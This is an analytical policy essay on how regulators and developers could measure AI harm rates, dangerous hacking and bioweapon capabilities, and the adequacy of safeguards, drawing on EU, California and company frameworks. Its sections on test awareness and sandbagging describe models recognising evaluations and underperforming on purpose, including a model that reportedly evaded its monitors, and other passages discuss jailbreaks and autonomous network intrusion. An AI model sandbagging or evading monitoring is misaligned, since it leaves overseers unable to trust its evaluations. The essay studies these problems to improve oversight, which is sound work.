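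Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users and 0.07 percent of them, or 490,000, show signs of crisis. With a tolerance of 10 percent above that baseline, the developer has to report once the number passes 539,000. If a new version raises the rate to 0.08 percent, the number reaches 560,000 and the developer has to report. Random variation is only about 700 people a week, so chance can't explain the increase. A chatbot with 200,000 users would have a baseline of 140 and a limit of 154, which it would exceed by chance about six weeks a year. Small developers would need a wider tolerance or a longer averaging period.

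A tolerance also detects only changes in the number of users in crisis. If 490,000 is already far too many, the developer still has nothing to report as long as the number holds steady, so a regulator would need an absolute limit as well. The figure doesn't show how much harm the chatbot caused, because some of those users would have been in crisis anyway. The rate could also rise because of a recession or because distressed people had started to find the chatbot useful. Regulators would want a comparison, for example between users who received a new version early and those who received it late.

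The measurements don't yet exist in a usable form. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. That category only partly overlaps with OpenAI's risk factors, so nobody can add the two figures or use them to tell which company's users are worse off. Both are one-off studies. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks could monitor operational losses this way only after regulators had standardised the categories. Until AI regulators do the same, each developer sets its own baseline and can change its reported rate by changing its distress-detection software, even if its users are no better or worse off.

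## Testing for high-impact and dangerous capabilities

Incident reports and harm rates describe what models have already done. To act before harm occurs, a regulator has to test what a model can do and needs a standard for judging the result. The EU AI Act sets that standard relative to the best other models, while developers' safety policies mostly set it at a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon.

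### Matching the most advanced models

Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition doesn't specify which models are the most advanced, which tasks count, or how close a score must be to qualify as a match. The word "recorded" is also hard to apply, because a laboratory may not have shared its best model's results with anyone outside.

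Take three invented models with scores out of 100:

| Model | Coding | Biology | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Hazel | 84 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| Maple | 40 | 92 | 12 | 48 |

If models are ranked by average score, Fir is the most advanced, and a rule that requires an equal score covers only Fir. Allowing a margin of five points would also cover Hazel. If a model only has to match the best score in any one field, the rule covers Fir and Maple but not Hazel, even though Hazel is much better overall than Maple. The Act's wording could support any of these rules.

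A rule that compares models by their test scores needs some margin. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a set of expert-level hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Without a margin, the rule would treat these two models differently even though the test found no clear difference between them. But GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent, and it is unclear whether a model 19 points behind the leader still counts as matching it.

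The Commission could answer these questions by adopting a general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score using published weights. The index could include the safety benchmarks proposed in the study for the Commission's research centre. It would apply the same test to every provider, but an average can hide a specialised danger, as it does with Maple.

A relative standard also rises with every new model. Hacker and colleagues object that a wide range of models, not just the most advanced, can cause manipulation, discrimination and similar harms. Models that are no longer the most advanced can also be dangerous hackers. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it could not break into a test network that two newer OpenAI models compromised in every completed run. On that comparison, it no longer matches the most advanced models, although it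 is as capable as it was in July.

### A protein model as a hard case

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses it to make a biological weapon. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

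Modest help at several steps can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack succeeds only when every step does, and a model makes each of four steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes about five times as likely to succeed. But Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps from ESM3's documentation and did not measure any such gains. They also cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

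Qureshi and colleagues estimate that training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still designate it, and Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences would support doing so. But only general-purpose models qualify, and the Commission's guidelines say these normally generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They recommend that the Commission interpret "significant generality" to include models that do many different tasks within one field, and revise its guidelines to match.

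Even then, the Commission would have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may well be better than those models at designing proteins, but it is worse than an ordinary chatbot at almost everything else. Like Maple, it qualifies only if matching the most advanced models in one field is enough.

The compute figure is also doubtful for the smallest version, which Qureshi and colleagues focus on because anyone can download it. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24, but the 6PD formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for its 1.4 billion parameters and their figure of 771 billion tokens. The larger number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which people can use only through the company's own service, with safety filters. If so, the downloadable model falls below even the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose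 models, and any case for designating it would have to be based on its capabilities.

### From a threat to a passing score

A fixed level of danger removes the comparison with other models, but someone has to choose the level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the levels at which the company's models need stronger safeguards. For hacking, getting from a danger to a test result takes five steps:

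1. Describe the threat. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a single attacker uses a model to hack military or industrial systems.
2. Work out what the model would have to be able to do. Here it would have to find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help.
3. Choose tasks that stand for that ability, such as writing exploits for 20 serious flaws in a web browser.
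4. Set a passing score, for instance half of the tasks.
5. Allow for error by deciding in advance how to treat an uncertain result.

The third step relies on the largest assumption, because a model that can exploit a browser may not be able to shut down a power station. The fifth step matters more than it seems to. Suppose a model solves 9 of the 20 tasks, just short of half. With so few tasks, its true success rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percent. The developer could be reasonably confident that the rate is below half only if the model solved five or fewer.

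OpenAI sets a threshold for a threat only if the threat is plausible, severe and measurable. It must also be one that could not be carried out with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring threats to be measurable is sensible for a testing programme, but it leaves serious dangers that nobody can yet measure without a threshold.

### Risk tiers in Europe and California

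Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to using this method by defining tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's tiers for the code and for SB 53. The lowest tier covers models that add little to what people can already do. The table summarises the upper two.

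| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological one without human intervention |
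| Loss of control | Does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert, and can reliably evade detection in various tests | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and can escape human control without monitors reliably noticing |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

The biological and hacking tiers come almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework, where Tier 2 is called "High" and Tier 3 "Critical". But the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document adopts California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI cut the dollar figure more than a hundredfold and left the abilities almost unchanged. Keeping the same abilities may be reasonable for biology, since a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000. It is harder to defend for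 hacking, because causing $1 billion in losses probably takes much less skill than causing $300 billion.

Whether the tiers are measurable is also debatable. The line between them depends partly on whether a target is "reasonably hardened" or "hardened", and the tier descriptions include no test for telling the two apart. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation because the company is still working out how to assess it and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

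Other companies have set different thresholds. In the 2025 versions of their policies, Anthropic had a threshold for biological weapons much like OpenAI's but no formal threshold for hacking, which it kept under review, while Google DeepMind had thresholds for both and an exploratory one for manipulation. A regulator therefore could not tell which developers had built dangerous models just by comparing their ratings.

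### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has applied the thresholds to hacking. On one set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, its models' best score rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November. The company then began evaluating every new model as though it could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026.

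The next threshold came six months later. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Either of two conditions is enough:

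- the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention
- it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

For the first condition, OpenAI's best evidence comes from expert-led tests on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are impressive, but they cover two kinds of software, while the condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI has not given a number.

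*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved 63 percent of the challenges rated Easy, 30 percent of the Medium ones, 39 percent of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. A sceptic could argue from this that Astra falls short of exploiting flaws "of all severity levels", although a flaw's severity isn't the same as how hard it is to exploit.

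### The British test network

The best outside evidence on the second condition came in December. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. It consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

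Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The median cost per success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78 percent. AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating, but how well it supports the rating depends on which words in the rating's definition one looks at.

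| Part of the definition | What the test showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| "End-to-end" | The models compromised the network without human help | Whether they could have got in from outside, because a setup error gave them extra internal access |
| "Novel strategies" | AISI planted no route, and the models tested hypotheses and built their own tools | Where a new strategy begins and a new combination of known techniques ends |
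| "Hardened targets" | The network had automated security controls, and experts had reviewed its design | How the models would fare against people who respond to an attack |
| "High level desired goal" | The models planned the attack themselves | Little |

The setup error considerably weakens the first row. The models had no login credentials, but AISI compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately. The evidence on novelty is stronger, since AISI describes the models' work as original security research of a kind it had not seen in its ranges.

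The test shows much less about defended networks. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, so a model could act conspicuously without anyone shutting it out. Suppose an attack takes 30 conspicuous actions, and each has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm that leads staff to stop the attack. A model that always succeeds on an undefended network would then succeed about 21 percent of the time. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could still try 100 such companies for $16,800 and expect to break into about 21 of them.

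Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. This gave the models fewer ways to break in, but also less to search through. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for the models' general abilities. But the test had no defenders, so the models could do worse against a company with good ones. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention defenders either, so the Critical rating can be correct even if defenders on well-staffed networks would stop most attacks.

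AISI tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. That was the right way to measure ability, but it means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

### Effort and spending

A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities, a process called elicitation. Better prompts, tools or software around the model can turn failure into success. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI also did not tune its tests for open-weight models and thinks they may have slightly underestimated those models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. OpenAI treats a one-off result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation could raise it.

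The number of tokens a model is allowed to use has a similar effect. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length that models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. But the estimate applies to models limited to 2.5 million tokens, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, forty times that limit, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

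A legal test would need to fix the budget, and the choice could decide the result. If AISI had stopped each Zero Energy run at $200, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra would have failed in at least half. A $200 limit would be unrealistically low, because a criminal gang would be willing to spend far more to break into a valuable network. The budget should probably reflect what the attacker in the threat scenario could afford, and regulators would have to allow more tokens as prices fall. On an earlier AISI range, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

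### Tests that wear out

Models now solve new tests about as fast as people can write them. Leading models had solved all of AISI's basic hacking tasks by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. A human expert would need about 20 hours for an attack of that length, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

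A test is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. This is a serious problem for the EU's relative standard, because a saturated test can't show which of them is more advanced. Saturation matters less for a fixed threshold, because if solving Zero Energy is good evidence of a dangerous ability, it remains so when many models can solve it.

A perfect score can also mean that the model has seen the answers. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that details of those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. The model would have passed the old test and failed the new one if the passing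 score had been 50 percent. Memorised answers may not explain the whole gap, since the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during the same evaluation, which it can't have memorised.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This awareness does not invalidate a capability test if the model still performs as well as it can. It is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass them.

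Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can make capability test scores misleading. Suppose a model can solve 70 percent of a set of tasks but recognises the test 41 percent of the time and fails on purpose whenever it does. It would score about 41 percent, below a passing mark of 60. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that Astra can underperform on evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so the finding shows what Astra can do, not what it tends to do unprompted. Still, a low score from a model of this kind is now weaker evidence that it lacks the capability being tested.

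The Preparedness Framework requires the company either to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. A developer could estimate that bound by training the model further on similar tasks and watching for a sudden jump in its score, which would suggest that the model already had the ability.

### Does the test measure the danger?

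Even when a model performs as well as it can on a fresh test, the result may not measure what the law is concerned with. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2025 a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 percent of the studies behind them used statistical methods to compare models. Comparisons made without such methods are a poor basis for a legal definition that depends on whether one model "matches" another.

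GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of Irregular's Easy challenges, 15 percent of the Medium ones and 17 percent of the Hard ones, and Astra also did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels may reflect what human experts find difficult, or the groups may contain too few challenges for the differences to be meaningful. Either way, a law that set its threshold at "solves Medium challenges" would rely on difficulty levels that don't get steadily harder for AI models.

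For biological weapons, a more direct approach is a human-uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed without it and 9 of 30 succeed with it. The success rate triples, but with groups this small, the true increase could be from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to 14 to 26 points. A trial that large takes so long that the developer may replace the model before the results arrive. To match OpenAI's threshold, the comparison group would also have to use only tools available in 2021, so that help from other chatbots doesn't raise the baseline.

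Expert judgement is quicker and can consider evidence that no benchmark captures. OpenAI's final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" that draws on test scores, expert attempts to misuse the model and outside evaluations. This makes the decision hard for anyone else to predict or repeat. But some of the evidence experts produce is easy to verify. If a model breaks into a fully updated browser, the browser's maker can reproduce the attack, and the success can't be the result of a leaked answer key or a poorly chosen passing score.

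Failures are much harder to interpret, because a model may fail through weak elicitation, a small budget or sandbagging. A developer can rule out a dangerous ability with some confidence only if the model, properly elicited, fails tasks much easier than the dangerous one. OpenAI therefore treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it, as it did with Astra for 25 days before confirming the rating. This precaution delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it also took extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covered.

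A company that is short of money or behind its rivals might more easily persuade itself that it can rule out a danger. A legislature could set the default itself, as the EU does with compute, by presuming that a large model has a dangerous ability until its developer's tests show otherwise. The law or a regulator would also have to specify the minimum budget, tools and elicitation for those tests, since a developer could otherwise rebut the presumption by testing its model badly.

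## Testing whether safeguards are adequate

A developer can usually still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening questions and answers with separate software, and checking who the users are. Laws and company policies require these safeguards to be "adequate" or "appropriate", or the remaining risk to be "acceptable".

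Words like "adequate" are harder to measure than the terms that determine which models a law covers. Whether a training run took more than 10^26 operations is a question of fact, even when people disagree about the count. Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires estimating the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place, and deciding how much risk the public should have to tolerate. Two experts could agree that a model will cause one disaster every thousand years on average and still disagree about whether to release it.

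The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. That purpose is to keep the risk acceptable, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the definition still leaves open whether safeguards are adequate. A regulator or developer can make the definition more specific with a numerical limit on risk, a list of required measures, a performance test or a safety case.

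### Numerical limits on risk

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that limit equals about one such failure every 20 years.

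Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test, because a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, notes that aviation regulators can rely on empirical data and well-understood failure modes. AI has little historical data, and it may fail in new ways. Its safeguards must also withstand people who deliberately look for ways around them, which is a different problem from parts wearing out.

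Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries require risks between two such limits to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding protections until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so it must sometimes pay for a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves. Critics say this rule is vague and discourages innovation.

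Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Differences between the activities explain some of this hundred-thousandfold range, but much of it probably reflects how cautious each regulator chose to be.

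Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies have since adopted capability thresholds much more than risk thresholds. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as the most common type. The EU's code lets companies choose whether to use risk estimates in its capability-based tiers. Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability of harm.

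### Calculating the residual risk

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model each year. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and one that does has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters is:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year

At one disaster a century, the risk is a hundred times too high if the tolerance is 0.0001 a year, or one disaster every 10,000 years. The developer could meet the tolerance by reducing the pass rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. It could also reduce the pass rate to 0.1 percent and cut the number of attempts tenfold, for example by checking users' identities more strictly.

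| Assumptions | Attempts a year | Chance of passing the safeguards | Chance of disaster after passing | Disasters a year | Multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Every input ten times lower | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Every input ten times higher | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Safeguards fail completely for one month a year | 1,000 | 9.25% on average | 0.1% | 0.0925 | 925 |

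If every input is off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer can therefore be off by a factor of a thousand, but that is unlikely. Suppose the errors are independent, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each have a 90 percent chance of staying within a factor of ten. The true figure then has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of about 54 of the estimate, which is between roughly 0.0002 and 0.5 disasters a year. The model has only about a 3 percent chance of meeting the tolerance, so even this very rough estimate is enough to reject it.

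The same uncertainty matters much more after the developer reduces its estimated risk a hundredfold. The estimate now equals the tolerance, but there is an even chance that the true risk is higher. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the tolerance, the developer would have to cut the estimate by another factor of 54, to about 0.000002 a year. The EU's code requires a "safety margin" for this kind of uncertainty but does not specify its size.

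The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each message to the model has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who sends 100 messages has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation should therefore use the success rate of a whole campaign of messages, not of a single message.

Attempts may not be independent either, because someone who finds a way around the safeguards can share it and raise everyone's chance of success at once. In the last row of the table, one month of complete failure causes about nine-tenths of the year's risk, so the developer could reduce risk more by fixing failures faster than by improving safeguards that already work well.

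Lawmakers would also have to decide what the tolerance covers. If each of 20 models is allowed to cause 0.0001 disasters a year, together they are allowed to cause 0.002. Koessler and colleagues recount that US space regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose whether to set a limit for each danger, each model, or everything a company offers.

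### Required measures

The EU's code lists required measures for protecting a model's weights from theft, and an inspector could check most of them without estimating a probability. They include multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff who might get access to the weights, and a review of who has access at least every six months. Each measure serves a stated objective, and a developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

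The developer also has to say which attackers its security should stop, including outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Even if a company completed every item on the list, such a group could still steal its model weights. A completed list is better evidence that a company took the measures than that they worked, so the code also calls for outside security reviews and practice attacks where appropriate.

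Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold if it had put the "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" in place. In the original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not implement adequate protections before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), calls for the company to publish risk reports and provides for outside review of them, an approach closer to a safety case than to a checklist.

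### Testing the safeguards

In a performance test, a red team (a group hired or assigned to attack a system) tries to get past the safeguards. The testers record how often they succeed and how much effort it takes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

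Britain's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested for them. But some systems have become much harder to break. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the newer one. The institute warns that protection varies greatly with the developer, the type of request and whether the weights are public.

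A law could require a model's safeguards to withstand expert testers for a minimum time. If testers broke one model's safeguards in 15 minutes and another's in 10 hours, the first model would fail a five-hour standard and the second would pass. But 10 hours is little obstacle to someone willing to spend months on an attack. And if the first person to succeed publishes the method, others may need only minutes.

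Expert hours may also become a less useful unit. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, a standard based on human effort will overstate how well a model is protected.

Showing that a pass rate is very low takes many attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true pass rate is below 1 percent. For a rate below 0.01 percent, which is what the developer in the earlier example needed, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

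Open-weight models need different tests because users can modify them. In October 2026 the institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily last after further training, a weakness that a test of the model as released would miss.

A performance test doesn't measure harm directly. A model may comply with a dangerous request but give a wrong answer, or one that a novice can't use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

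### Building a safety case

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough. The simplest version argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If it has the ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for doing so:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
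2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence about how well they work, including from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The last step still requires a standard for what is sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) provides one by converting red-team results into expected harm and comparing that with a threshold. The paper treats safeguards as a way to delay attackers, who may give up or never start if getting around them takes months.

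Their risk model combines the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful one, how long attackers will persist, and the chance of success after a given time. An attempt counts if a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The risk added by the AI model is the expected damage with the safeguarded AI model minus the expected damage without any AI model.

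In a simplified version, attackers make 50 attempts a year. An attacker who persists long enough has a 2 percent chance of success, and one who gives up earlier has no chance.

| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 12 months | 2% | 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 3 months | 40% | 0.4 |
| Model with safeguards | 8 months | 5% | 0.05 |

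The safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the model adds from 0.38 to 0.03 a year, or by about 92 percent. If the tolerance is 0.01 added attacks a year, the developer still can't release the model.

The developer also has to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. In the example, Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access once it sees the risk rising towards the threshold. They simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards and found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. That conclusion depends on attacks being slow, and they leave open what to do about threats that could cause harm within days.

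A safety case makes it easier to see which claims an argument depends on, but some of those claims may be weak. In the example, the evidence for several important claims is "expert assessment". Another claim, that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, is based partly on the observation that models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform without its monitors noticing, which makes that assumption harder to defend, so a developer relying on it today would need new evidence.

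### Who decides that it is enough

SB 53 leaves the developer to decide whether its safeguards are adequate. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

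The law bans materially false statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer honestly estimates a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, calls that acceptable and follows its framework, the section gives officials no power to overrule the developer.

Outsiders also disagree about how well the state can check what developers say. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims about their risks and safeguards. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statutory text supports ARI on this point because it requires developers to publish summaries but does not require an official to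 test the underlying safeguards.

A developer that signs the EU's code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though it may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the developer must test them more thoroughly the more its case for proceeding depends on them. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.

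The developer then sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at its full abilities. The developer normally submits the report by the time the model goes on the market, but can do so up to 15 business days later if it has supplied an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith.

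The code doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before release. The Commission enforces the AI Act and can dispute a developer's reasoning, but there is no official maximum risk to judge that reasoning against. The Commission would have to show that the tests were poor, that the margin was too small or that the developer's own criteria were unreasonable.

### Are the numbers worth having?

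Critics of numerical risk estimates call them false precision. The figure of 0.01 disasters a year in the earlier example came from multiplying three guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They point to the lack of data on past failures, and to the split in relevant knowledge between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

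A legal limit could also make the estimates worse. A company that needs a result below 0.0001 can choose slightly lower inputs until it gets one, and the calculation will make the result look objective. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step. An assessor who estimates only how often attacks pass the safeguards, without seeing the other inputs, would find it harder to manipulate the final result. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own.

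They reply to the critics that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. If a disaster would kill 1,000 people and a model causes 0.01 disasters a year, releasing it means accepting ten expected deaths a year, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a common unit lets a company compare dangers. If it estimates 0.01 disasters a year from hacking and 0.0001 from biological weapons, with similar harm from each, it should probably spend its next safety dollar on preventing hacking.

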